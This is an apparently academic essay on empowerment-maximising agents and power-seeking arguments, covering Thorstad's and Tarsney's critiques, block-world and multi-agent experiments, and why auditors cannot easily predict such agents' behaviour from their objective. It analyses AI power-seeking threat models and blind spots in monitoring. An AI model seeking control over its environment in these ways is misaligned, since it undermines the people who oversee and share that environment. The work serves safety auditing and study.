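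An agent rewarded for empowerment has a known goal, so predicting its behaviour doesn't require averaging over possible goals. The corresponding result follows from the KL radius, which doesn't change when states are relabelled and cannot shrink when reachable distributions are added. So if $s$ offers a relabelled copy of everything that $s'$ offers, $s$ has at least as much empowerment. Where the first theorem ranks two states for most reward functions, empowerment ranks them the same way or ties them.

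Several of Thorstad's objections are therefore weaker for agents rewarded for control. One is that an agent acts on its own values, so facts about shuffled versions of those values are little help in predicting what it will do. For an agent rewarded for control, there are no shuffled values to consider. Thorstad also points out that people who could use more money mostly don't rob banks, because they value other things too. A reward that measures only control includes no other values to restrain the agent, although a developer can add some.

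Another objection imagines Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. By the second theorem, most reward functions should favour entering it. Thorstad concludes that either the threat is easy to remove, by offering agents a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents seek. Counting states is the right guide for an empowerment-maximising agent, however. A Dreamland of 1,000 states, each one step from all the others, offers 9.97 bits of empowerment, and the agent will enter if it can find no more than that outside. Dreamland provides this empowerment only if the measured variables distinguish its states, so an agent rewarded for control over boxes would gain nothing by entering.

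Thorstad argues that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that a further argument is needed to show that agents would disempower humanity. The same is true of the empowerment formula. It predicts that an agent will seek control over the measured variables, up to the logarithm of the number of states it can distinguish, but how much harm this does depends on what those variables are and who else needs them.

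In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it has every prospect it would have if it died, and normally others too. A larger set of prospects is at least as good for any agent that maximises expected utility. But Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

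The proof compares two kinds of influence over $n$ possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first, while an agent that wants only to reach one prefers the second.

Empowerment ranks the two options without any further information. With four outcomes, ruling one out is worth 0.42 bits and tripling one is worth 0.21 bits. With 20 outcomes, the values are 0.074 and 0.079 bits, so the order reverses. An auditor can therefore predict an empowerment-maximising agent's choice in cases where the general argument about power doesn't predict one, but the prediction depends on how the developer divides the world into outcomes.

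Tarsney expects the general argument to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Having that power also gives the agent the highest possible empowerment if the measured variables distinguish those outcomes, so both arguments lead to the same prediction in this case.

### The claim that ideal agents maximise empowerment

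*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims more broadly that an ideal reward-maximising agent would also maximise empowerment. This ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because the calculation is infinite. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans.

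Let $\zeta_i$ be Self-AIXI's prediction of its own action at step $i$, and $\pi^*_i$ the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi write the variational lower bound on empowerment over $k$ steps as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big] + \mathcal{E}$$

As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the divergence goes to zero. The bound then reaches its maximum, which is the basis for the claim that the agent maximises empowerment.

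This argument is mistaken because a tighter bound improves the estimate of empowerment without giving the agent more control. When the divergence vanishes, the bound equals the empowerment of the agent's current state, which may be close to zero. For the box with two buttons, an exact guessing network gives an estimate of 0.53 bits, but it gives the agent no reason to look for a box where it would have more control. To show that the agent seeks control, Hayashi and Takahashi would have to show that it chooses states where $\mathcal{E}$ itself is large.

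The derivation has two other weak points. First, the abstract describes the divergence as an established term of Self-AIXI, but the paper's equations reduce to the original Self-AIXI only when that term's weight is zero. Second, the outcome in the formula is a history, which by the paper's definition includes the agent's actions. Taken literally, this means that every action sequence can be identified from its outcome and every state gets the same score, as happened in the corridor when the measured variables included a log of recent actions.

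Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments, and a simple example contradicts their general claim. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward for every step it spends in a cell it cannot leave, and no reward anywhere else. An ideal reward maximiser would enter the cell and stay there, with zero empowerment. They are right that an agent with an added empowerment reward would prefer the region with more control when two regions give the same reward otherwise. That preference comes from the added reward, so an auditor should check whether the developer included one before using the empowerment formula to predict what an agent will do.

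## Why the particular behaviour cannot be read off the objective

An auditor can work out from the empowerment formula that a control-seeking warehouse robot will tend to avoid dead ends. Predicting where it will park also requires the floor plan, the robot's abilities, the estimator and sometimes the random numbers drawn in training. There are six reasons why the particular behaviour is harder to predict than the kind of behaviour, and any one of them can be enough to make a forecast fail.

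### The environment supplies the content

Mutual information depends only on probabilities. If $f$ gives every future state a new name, and no two states the same name, then

$$I(Z; f(S_+)\mid s) = I(Z; S_+\mid s)$$

Suppose a robot rewarded for control is in a building with a control room full of switches at the east end and an empty storeroom at the west end. The robot goes east. If the two rooms were swapped, it would go west. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so someone who has only the formula can't tell which way the robot will go.

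The robot's body affects its behaviour as much as the building does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this in a world of cubic cells inspired by Minecraft. Each turn, the agent takes one of twelve actions: it steps in one of four directions, takes or places a block in one of six adjacent cells, destroys the block it is carrying, or does nothing. It can carry one block at a time.

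Before each move, the program simulates the result of every action. From each result it tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts the different places where the agent ends up. The agent then takes the action with the highest count. Only the agent's position is measured, so blocks affect the count only by helping or hindering the agent's movement.

Salge and colleagues put three bodies in the same shaft, which was three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. Each body ran the same control program for 1,000 turns.

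| Body | How it moves | What it typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Can step up one block, and falls | Dug down, then built staircases to the upper levels |
| Non-climbing | Cannot step up, and falls | Stayed where it was and left the ground almost untouched |
| Flying | Moves freely up and down | Cleared the central shaft and often left the corners standing |

The non-climbing agent would have trapped itself by digging. Its estimate still counted the places it could reach by digging, so it kept a high score by never going there. Salge and colleagues also calculated what each finished world would offer the other bodies, and found that the climbing and flying agents had each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

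They point out that an observer could tell how the agent moves by looking at the finished blocks. A forecaster has to do the reverse and predict how the blocks will end up from the agent's body and the ground. This requires a model of climbing, falling and digging, none of which appears in the objective.

Skill-discovery objectives also leave the particular behaviour open. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that an agent has largely met the mutual-information objective once an observer can infer the code from the behaviour. Any further structure has to come from another source. The paper examines five existing methods and finds that this source is, for example, recorded reference motions in one and task rewards in another. Its own method uses competitive games. An auditor can inspect additions like these, and they may be a better guide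 to what the agent will do than the mutual-information term.

### Many solutions earn the same score

Suppose a robot has eight skill codes and can reliably bring about any of 20 outcomes. The best possible score is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the robot achieves it with any eight different outcomes. There are

$$\binom{20}{8} = 125{,}970$$

ways to choose the eight outcomes and $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to match them to the codes. That makes about 5.1 billion perfect solutions.

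A different matching is often harmless, since the robot has the same eight behaviours under different numbers. It matters if an operator retrains the robot and keeps using code 3, expecting the old behaviour. The choice of outcomes matters more. If one of the 20 outcomes is "parked across the fire exit", 50,388 of the possible sets, or 40%, include it. Training may favour some sets over others, so this share is not the probability that the trained robot will have that skill.

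With 20 codes, the maximum rises to 4.32 bits and every perfect solution includes all 20 outcomes. The auditor can then be sure that a perfectly trained robot has a skill for blocking the exit, but can't tell which code selects it. Adding codes, up to the number of outcomes, therefore makes the robot's abilities easier to predict.

Some methods narrow the choice further. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies contrastive successor features, the method that scores a code $z$ by how well it matches movement on a learned map $\phi$. It argues that if the skills are diverse enough, the learned map is identifiable, meaning that different training runs should learn essentially the same map. "Diverse" here means that an ideal classifier could infer the code from any two consecutive states.

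This result limits how far the learned maps can differ, but the numbering of the skills remains open. The codes in this method are directions drawn evenly from a sphere. If $R$ rotates both the map and the codes, every score stays the same:

$$(R\phi)^{\top}(Rz) = \phi^{\top}z$$

A code that sends a robot north after one training run may therefore send it south-east after another.

### The best score barely changes while the best choice jumps

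Suppose the robot can reach 1,001 arrangements of boxes from one parking spot and 1,000 from another at the opposite end of the building. The empowerment of the two spots differs by $\log_2(1001/1000) \approx 0.0014$ bits. If somebody moves a shelf and the first spot loses two arrangements, the maximum empowerment falls by the same amount, but the best parking spot is now at the other end of the building.

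No realistic estimate is accurate enough to settle such a case. Salge and colleagues counted the reachable places for each available action in one of their block worlds, and the early counts were all between 55 and 65. That range spans 0.24 bits, about 170 times the difference between the parking spots, yet they say that random sampling could easily change how the actions rank.

Errors can also favour one kind of place consistently. Take two places that both offer ten reachable states. At the first, a random sequence of actions is equally likely to end in any of the ten. At the second, 91% of sequences end in the same state and 1% end in each of the others. Salge and colleagues approximate the number of states that $m$ random sequences will find as

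$$|S| - \sum_{s\in S}\big(1-p(s)\big)^m$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that a random sequence ends in $s$. With 100 sequences, this gives almost exactly 10 states for the first place and 6.7 for the second, or 3.32 against 2.75 bits. The true values are equal, so the sampling method alone makes the agent choose the first place. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an agent is less likely to lose a state that it can reach in many ways.

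Like the best place, the best mix of actions can change abruptly when the environment changes slightly. Suppose a box has three buttons and two lamps. Button A lights the left lamp, and buttons B and C both light the right one. The capacity is 1 bit, and an agent achieves it by pressing A half the time and dividing the other half between B and C however it likes. If C lights the wrong lamp once in a million presses, the only optimal mix is half A and half B. If B has the fault instead, the only optimal mix is half A and half C. The capacity is exactly 1 bit in all three cases.

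When two options nearly tie, the agent's choice is hard to predict, but the agent also gains almost nothing by choosing one over the other. People nearby may still care a great deal which it chooses, for example if one of the parking spots blocks an exit.

### Control over a useless toy counts in full

A valve with two positions offers 1 bit, and a decorative dial with ten settings offers 3.32 bits. If they are at opposite ends of a room and the robot has time to use only one, it goes to the dial, but if somebody removes the dial, it goes to the valve. Predicting whether the robot will use the valve therefore requires a complete list of everything else it could operate, including things that seem unimportant.

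Belikov describes a failure he calls "camping on a toy", in which the agent finds a switch that has many settings, is easy to operate and responds predictably, and keeps flipping it. He compares this to the way computer games can hook people. He expects some version of the problem with every information-based reward, and thinks changing the agent probably can't solve it.

Another of Belikov's examples is an agent that can see an image and change its pixels. If the image has 20 by 20 black-and-white pixels and the agent has time to set all of them, the agent has 400 bits of control. A drawing of a face earns no more than any other pattern, and nearly all patterns look like static, so Belikov expects the agent to produce static. He suggests adding rewards for structure within each image and for variety across images, but says that barcodes and repeated textures might then score highly.

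Belikov's proposed remedy for camping is to make energy scarce. Every action uses energy, and an agent that runs low moves weakly and unpredictably, which reduces its control over what happens next. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore has a reason to look for food even though eating earns no reward. Belikov expects a cycle of foraging, acting and returning to recharge. He proposes to test this in a world of predators and prey that contains a controllable toy, and to compare it with a version in which energy has no effect on movement.

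Belikov proposes this experiment but reports no results from it. The remedy would interrupt the camping without making the toy any less attractive. A recharged agent could go straight back to the dial, and if the dial were next to the charger, the agent would hardly have to leave it. The problem may be worse in continuous worlds, where a trivial object can offer an unlimited number of bits.

### Early choices persist

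The second experiment by Salge and colleagues shows when a particular action is predictable. A stream of lava divides a world of five by six by five cells, and the agent starts on the smaller side. Lava kills an agent in any adjacent cell and flows into gaps beside or below it. Nearly all the agents immediately picked up a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed, but their behaviour diverged after that.

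Each agent looked only one action ahead before evaluating its options, so it did not plan the bridge. Picking up a block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach. Salge and colleagues suggest that the agents all built the bridge because it brought a large gain, whereas the staircases and holes they made afterwards brought smaller ones. Someone who knew the layout could have predicted the bridge by calculating those gains.

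In the third experiment, the world is eight cells long, three wide and seven high, with earth in the lowest four layers. The agent starts in one corner, and a block of lava in another corner spreads every five turns. Every run has the same start, body and control program, so the differences between runs come only from the random sequences used to estimate empowerment.

The agents first moved to the middle, where they dug, placed blocks and wandered about. The lava began to restrict them at around turn 10. What they did next depended on how they had already changed the ground:

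- Most often, the agent put a block down at the level of the lava and stood on it. Some of these islands were a single block, on which the agent then did nothing.
- The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it and excavate tunnels underneath, leaving the ceiling intact.
- In other runs, the agent completed a dam or a trench, usually with the help of blocks that it had moved earlier for no purpose connected with the lava.

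No agent died in about 50 trials, which supports the forecast that they would try to survive, although a death rate of up to about 6% would also be consistent with this result. The formula is much less useful for predicting whether the result will be an island, a tunnel or a dam. An agent in the tunnels ended up with more reachable places than one on an island, so a forecaster who assumed that the agent would find the better of the two would have predicted tunnels, but the island was the most common result.

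Early choices can also trap an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the only route between the two parking spots is a narrow passage from which the robot can reach just 512 arrangements, or 9 bits. Crossing from the slightly worse spot costs 0.97 bits for one step and then gains 0.0014 bits on every later step. The move pays only if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.9658}{0.00144} \approx 670$$

so the robot has to look about 670 steps ahead on average. With a shorter outlook it stays at whichever spot it reaches first, and an auditor who wants to predict where it parks needs to know where it starts.

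### The estimator and the policy train each other

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes skill discovery as a cooperative game between the policy and the network that predicts the skill. Each adapts to patterns in the other's behaviour, including those that arose by chance.

A small example shows how a chance difference becomes lasting. Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills and can enter a left or a right room. Skill 1 goes left with probability $x$, skill 2 goes right with probability $x$, and the network guesses the skill from the room as well as possible. Skill 1 then earns $1+\log_2 x$ bits for going left and $1+\log_2(1-x)$ for going right.

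| $x$ | Skill 1 goes left | Skill 1 goes right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −1.32 | 2.00 |

At exactly 50% the agent has no reason to change. A few chance steps to the left early in training give skill 1 a small incentive to go left more often. Going left more often makes the network more confident, which increases the incentive further. A few steps to the right would have produced the opposite arrangement. Both arrangements end at 1 bit. The random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, can determine which one develops.

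With more skills and a larger world, the seed can affect which places the agent learns to reach as well as how it numbers them. The behaviour also depends on details of the estimator. *VendiRL* (2025) notes that the network can tell skills apart only if they lead the agent to observe distinct regions of the feature space, so a developer who chooses different features changes which differences earn a reward. The developer also chooses the distribution of the codes. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* uses codes that are sets of proportions, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, as a compromise between expressive skills and accurate guesses.

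*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* gives some indication of how much the rest of the learning system contributes. It tested 24 intrinsic objectives in a common framework, with three ways of learning a representation of the world. On 25 movement tasks where agents received body measurements, many of the entropy and competency objectives prepared them for later tasks better than random exploration did. Many of the same objectives gave no benefit in Craftax-Classic, where agents received images.

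The paper suggests that methods based on variational estimates of mutual information may have particular trouble with images. It also reports that competency objectives did better in Craftax-Classic with representations that do not try to reconstruct the image. These tests measured performance on later tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviour during training. But they show that an objective's name is a poor basis for predicting how well an agent will do in a new environment.

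The ant is more direct evidence that the estimator affects behaviour, because it either reached the centre or hardly moved depending on its classifier.

### Objectives that sound alike

"Keep your options open" describes several objectives, and they do not produce the same behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared empowerment with an objective that rewards an agent for taking many different paths. Their path-occupancy agent maximises

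$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards varied actions and the second rewards varied results of the same action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. Both kinds of agent avoid death, since a dead agent has no control and no further paths. They treat noise differently, because empowerment subtracts the second term and path occupancy adds it whenever $\beta$ is positive.

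Suppose an agent has nine actions, including staying still. In a quiet room, each action always leads to a different result. In a noisy room, every action sends the agent to one of eight neighbouring cells at random. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability and both weights are 1, the path-occupancy reward is 3.17 bits per step in the quiet room and 6.17 in the noisy one. One-step empowerment is also 3.17 bits in the quiet room, but zero in the noisy one.

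Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran the path-occupancy agent in an arena with a noisy room. The agent spent more time in that room as $\beta$ rose, but less when it looked further ahead, because it could not reliably get to food from the room.

Both kinds of agent also ran without the noise in an arena of four rooms. Each room had food in one corner, and the agents lost energy at every step. The path-occupancy agent stored up energy and travelled through all four rooms. The empowerment agent, with a five-step horizon, settled near the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places. It then alternated between there and the food, which it went to when its energy ran low.

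The other test was a cart with a pole hinged to it. A run ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of the track. The path-occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. The empowerment agent, with a three-step horizon, held it near upright with constant small corrections, and so did an agent that earned 1 point for every step it survived. Empowerment sounds more like path occupancy than like a reward for survival, yet it produced much the same behaviour as the survival reward.

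Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the empowerment agent's paths "highly predictable". The only randomness came from approximations in calculating empowerment, and more precise calculation reduced it. An empowerment-maximising agent can therefore be very predictable to someone who knows its environment and has calculated or observed what it does, but it is difficult for a forecaster to get that information beforehand.

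The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two formulas. The empowerment agents chose the best next state using short horizons, while the path-occupancy agents planned for the long run. An empowerment agent that also planned for the long run might have travelled more. The path-occupancy objective also rewards random actions directly, so some of the variety in its agents' behaviour follows from its definition.

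### What an algorithm can compute

Even with the full transition table, some questions about control have no general algorithm. The clearest result is in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2022), which studies *memoryless* channels with finitely many inputs and outputs. In these channels, as in the box with three buttons, each result depends only on the current input. The capacity of such a channel can be computed to any accuracy, but the paper proves that no single program can find an optimal mix of inputs for every channel with at least three inputs and two outputs.

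Programs can't always closely approximate an optimal mix either. The distance between two mixes is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so for the box, "half A, half B" and "half A, half C" are a distance of 1 apart. Boche and colleagues proved that, for any fixed distance less than one half, no program can always find a mix within that distance of an optimal one.

The box shows why. The program receives the fault rates of B and C as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. If both rates are exactly zero, it must still give an answer after seeing finitely many approximations, and those are also consistent with a tiny fault in B or a tiny fault in C. These two cases have different optimal mixes, and any answer is at least one half away from at least one of them.

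The theorem applies to a program that must work for every channel. Boche and colleagues note that each individual channel has an optimal mix that some algorithm can compute. The difficulty in the example also disappears if the table lists a fault rate as exactly zero, as a table from a designer's simulator might.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can still find a mix that performs almost as well as the best one, and Pinto and Ribeiro note that its estimate of capacity never gets worse from one round to the next. An auditor can therefore know how much control is available without knowing whether the algorithm's mix resembles the best one.

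The problem is harder for channels with memory, which have an internal state that each input can change. *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) proves that no algorithm can calculate the capacity of every such channel to within one fifth of a bit, even if the channels have only ten inputs, two outputs and 62 internal states, and every probability is an exact fraction.

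The proof uses a channel with two input registers, one that steers the channel's internal state and one that carries the message. The channel transmits the message perfectly in certain states and produces noise in all the others. Its capacity depends on how reliably the best sequence of steering inputs, of any length, can reach a state that transmits perfectly. Mathematicians already knew that no general algorithm can determine that reliability.

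*Shannon Meets Turing* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2020) also proved that no general algorithm can compute or approximate the capacity of channels with finitely many internal states. *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues, 2022) proved that the capacity remains uncomputable when the sender can see earlier outputs before choosing the next input, much as a reactive agent can.

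In these results, capacity means the rate of communication over an unlimited number of uses. Empowerment with a fixed horizon differs because the starting state, the actions and the number of steps are all fixed. Each action sequence is then one input to a memoryless channel with a finite table of outcome probabilities. Its value is computable, so the theorems about channels with memory do not apply. They would matter if a developer defined control as a long-run rate in a world with hidden states.

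The obstacle in finite worlds is the amount of computation required. With twelve actions and 15 steps, the block world has about $1.5\times 10^{16}$ action sequences, some seven million times as many as in Pinto and Ribeiro's largest calculation. Salge and colleagues could use 1,000 samples because their world had no noise, so reaching a place once proved that the agent could reach it again. They say their sampling method does not carry over directly to noisy worlds.

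### Task rewards also produce surprises

A critic could reply that none of this is specific to rewards for control. Suppose a robot that can't move diagonally is rewarded for reaching the opposite corner of an empty ten-by-ten grid in the fewest steps. It has 48,620 equally good routes, so its developer can't predict the route from the reward either.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed something similar in an arena where a prey animal could lure a predator around an obstacle and then get to the food. An agent that earned 1 point for each step it survived went clockwise on up to 90% of these circuits, although its reward did not depend on direction. The path-occupancy agent went both ways about equally often.

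A task reward does also leave particular actions open, and ties, early choices and random seeds affect task-trained agents too. But all 48,620 routes end in the same corner, so we can predict where a competent robot will end up even when we can't predict its route. For the robot with eight skills and 20 outcomes, the objective leaves the destinations open as well.

Salge and colleagues also compare their agent with one that loses points for touching lava. They accept that the penalised agent would probably learn to avoid lava too, but it would respond only to the lava, whereas theirs went on to dig caves and build bridges. An auditor of the penalised agent can at least start from the outcome the developer wrote down.

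The difference is one of degree, because a developer also specifies something by choosing which variables to measure. If the reward counts only the positions of three cubes, the auditor knows which objects the agent will try to control, but not where it will put them. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent rewarded for control was no harder to predict than the one rewarded for surviving.

### Running the agent instead of deriving its behaviour

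Another reply is that nobody needs to derive the behaviour if they can simulate it. Anyone with the block world's program, starting state and random seed can run the simulation and see whether the agent builds an island or a tunnel. They can then predict the behaviour before any real run, even though it does not follow from the objective alone.

On this reply, the forecast comes from the whole system, including the environment and the seed, so an auditor who receives only a description of the reward still cannot make it. The reply also holds only if the simulator is accurate enough. The block-world agents had an exact model of their world, which a warehouse operator will not have. Where two parking spots differ by one arrangement in a thousand, an operator whose simulator leaves out a single movable box could predict the wrong one.

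The number of simulations an auditor needs depends on whether the policy is final. If training has finished and the policy is fixed, the auditor can test that policy and ignore other seeds. If the developer plans to retrain it, the auditor also needs to test policies trained from other seeds. Suppose that one training run in 20 produces a robot with a skill for blocking the fire exit. An auditor who did five runs would have a 77% chance of never seeing the problem, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

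An auditor can learn more from each simulation by also recording the scores of the options the agent rejected. If the best option outscores the others by much more than the likely error in the simulator and the estimator, as the bridge over the lava may have done, the agent will probably make the same choice in the real environment. If two options are nearly tied, the auditor should assume that the agent may take either and check that both are safe.

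## Several control-seeking agents in one environment

An agent rewarded for control treats anything it can't determine, including other agents' choices, as noise. Adding a second agent can therefore change what the first one controls, even if the first agent's body, its reward formula and the building it operates in stay the same.

A staircase light has a switch at each end, one set by agent A and the other by agent B. Each switch is either up or down, and the light is on when the switches differ. Neither agent can see the other's switch. If B always leaves its switch down, A determines whether the light is on and has 1 bit of control. If B puts its switch up on a random 10% of steps, A has 0.53 bits, as in the box with 10% swapping, because B has the same effect as the faulty wiring. If B sets its switch at random with even odds, A has no control.

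Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) analysed this arrangement, among others, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. The lamp carries one bit per step, and the agents can only divide it. If they take turns, each has the full bit on every other step. If both choose at random on every step, each has zero bits.

Whether coordination matters can depend on which actions the agents have. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents side by side in a row of cells, where neither could enter the other's cell. When the agents could only move left or right, together they could send 2 bits into the environment, with or without coordination. When they could also stay put, they could send 2.5 bits acting independently and 2.58 bits if they coordinated.

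An agent's empowerment in a group thus has no value until someone states an assumption about how the others act.

### Each agent as noise in the others' channels

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin, April 2026) assumes that the other agents push at random, each in the way that would give it the most control. The paper starts from the linearised method described earlier, which treats an agent's pushes as the input to a Gaussian channel and its later state as the output. With several agents there are several channels, and each agent's pushes also affect the other agents' later states. Engineers call this an *interference channel*, and crosstalk between telephone lines is a familiar example.

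Let $F_{nm}$ record how much small pushes by agent $m$ shift the measured variables of agent $n$. Let $S_m$ describe how agent $m$ spreads its pushes over the possible directions and moments, and let $W_n$ be the noise in agent $n$'s sensor. The total noise that agent $n$ faces is

$$\Sigma_n = W_n + \sum_{m\neq n} F_{nm}\,S_m\,F_{nm}^{\top}$$

and its empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{S_n}\ \frac12 \log_2 \frac{\left|F_{nn}S_nF_{nn}^{\top} + \Sigma_n\right|}{\left|\Sigma_n\right|}$$

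where the bars are determinants and $S_n$ must stay within the agent's power limit. Each agent's best spread depends on everyone else's, so the program has to search for all of them together. The method is *iterative water-filling*:

1. Follow the path that the whole system would take if no agent acted, and calculate every $F_{nm}$ along it.
2. Give each agent any spread of pushes within its power limit.
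3. Pick one agent, hold the others' spreads fixed, add their interference to its noise and find its best spread by water-filling.
4. Do the same for the next agent, using the spreads just updated, and keep going round until they almost stop changing.
5. Let each agent take the action that most increases its own empowerment at the next state, on the assumption that the others do nothing in that step. Then start again from the new state.

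A small example illustrates steps 2 to 4. Two identical agents, A and B, can each push in a good direction, where the floor of the water tank has height 0.5, and in a poor one, where it has height 1. Each agent has one unit of power. Each unit that one agent uses in a direction raises the other's floor there by 0.5. B initially uses no power.

| Update | Floor, good and poor | Power, good and poor |
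|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| B | 0.88 and 1.13 | 0.63 and 0.38 |
| A | 0.81 and 1.19 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| B | 0.84 and 1.16 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| Both, in the limit | 0.83 and 1.17 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

A would have 0.82 bits of empowerment alone. In the limit, each agent has 0.61.

This limit is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither agent can gain by changing its own spread while the other's stays the same. Both agents can still do worse there than they would under an agreement. If one used only the good direction and the other only the poor one, and they swapped regularly, each would average 0.65 bits. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) describes the same problem, a prisoner's dilemma, among competing radio and telephone users.

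There may also be more than one equilibrium. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) gives conditions under which the updates reach a single equilibrium from any starting point. Roughly, the agents' effects on each other must be weak enough compared with their effects on themselves. The condition fails if each unit of power in the example raises the other agent's floor by 2 instead of 0.5. If the program then updates the agents one at a time, the first ends up with the good direction and 0.79 bits, and the other gets the poor direction and 0.50 bits. If it updates both at once from an even split, they end up switching together between the two directions forever. An auditor should therefore check whether the condition holds in the states that matter, and in what order the program updates the agents.

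Knowing the equilibrium also does little to predict what the agents will do, because the program uses the random pushes only to score a state. It treats the other agents as pushing at random in step 3 and as doing nothing in step 5, but each of them is acting to increase its own empowerment. The program can find an equilibrium at every step even if the group never settles.

Linearising ignores effects that require a large action and, when there are several agents, effects that require them to act together. If a crate moves only when two robots push it together, the calculation assigns zero control over it to each robot, so it omits a reason for them to cooperate.

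### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply torque only at its own pendulum's hinge, and its measured variable was that pendulum's angle. The horizon was 1.3 seconds. They varied the two torque limits and counted a pendulum as "up" if it was within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were comparable, both could rise together. Neither agent rose with less than about 0.5 units of torque. Each agent generally had less empowerment when both were up than the stronger one had when it dominated, so the cooperation doesn't show that a strong agent would choose an equal partner.

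In a test by Tiomkin and colleagues, a single pendulum swung up and balanced. With two unequal agents, the weaker one does not do the same, even though its objective is unchanged. Someone who had seen only the single-pendulum test might therefore predict its behavior wrongly.

In another set of runs, the right-hand agent chose the actions that most increased the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent still maximized its own. The left pendulum then rose over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not rise when each agent maximized its own empowerment. Giving the helper more torque widened the range further. A weak motor is therefore poor evidence that an agent can't reach a state if a stronger agent nearby may help it. Because a helper serves only its assigned agent, the assistants discussed in the next section can leave bystanders with less control.

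### One flock splits and another holds together

The second simulation used 125 agents in a Vicsek flock, a standard model in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues let each agent also control how sharply it turned, and measured its control over its own heading. They tracked the group with the *order parameter*

$$\phi = \left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\right|$$

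where $\hat v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction agent $i$ is moving. It is 1 if all the agents move the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out.

With the ordinary alignment rule alone, the order parameter rose towards 1 and average empowerment fell, as the agents became locked into the common heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher and the order parameter stayed near 0. The agents still moved in an organised way, starting from random headings and forming threads, then a single band in which two streams moved in opposite directions.

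A monitor that tracked only the order parameter $\phi$ would miss this pattern. If 63 agents go one way and 62 go the opposite way, $\phi$ is 0.008, which looks like complete disorder. Doubling every heading angle before averaging solves the problem, because opposite headings become equal. The result is near 1 for two opposing streams and near 0 for random headings.

The two streams would also be hard to predict from any one agent's calculation, because they extend across the whole flock while each agent responds almost entirely to its neighbours. In three random states of the flock, agents less than 1.8 units apart influenced each other about 700 times as strongly as those 1.8 to 3.5 units apart.

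A third simulation had 100 agents. One "leader" maximised its own empowerment, and the other 99 maximised the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader moved against them.

In an earlier model, agents with a similar aim flocked together. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated discs on an open plane. Each disc had a ring of 40 light sensors, and each sensor registered whether another disc blocked its view. At each step a disc could go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It looked four steps ahead, assumed that the others would keep going straight, and chose the move that led to the largest number of distinct views. Any future in which it hit another disc ended at the collision, so collisions reduced the number of views it could reach.

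Fifty such agents formed a tight flock with an order parameter of about 0.98. An agent close to its neighbours can change its view a lot by moving slightly, whereas a distant one sees the flock as a small dark patch wherever it goes. Agents that fly in different directions soon lose this variety of views, so a well-aligned flock gives each agent the most views to choose from. When the horizon was shorter than four steps, agents increasingly broke away, and widely scattered or disordered agents formed several separate flocks.

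| | Shah and colleagues | Charlesworth and Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Measured variables | The agent's own heading | The agent's view of the others |
| Built-in alignment | Yes | No |
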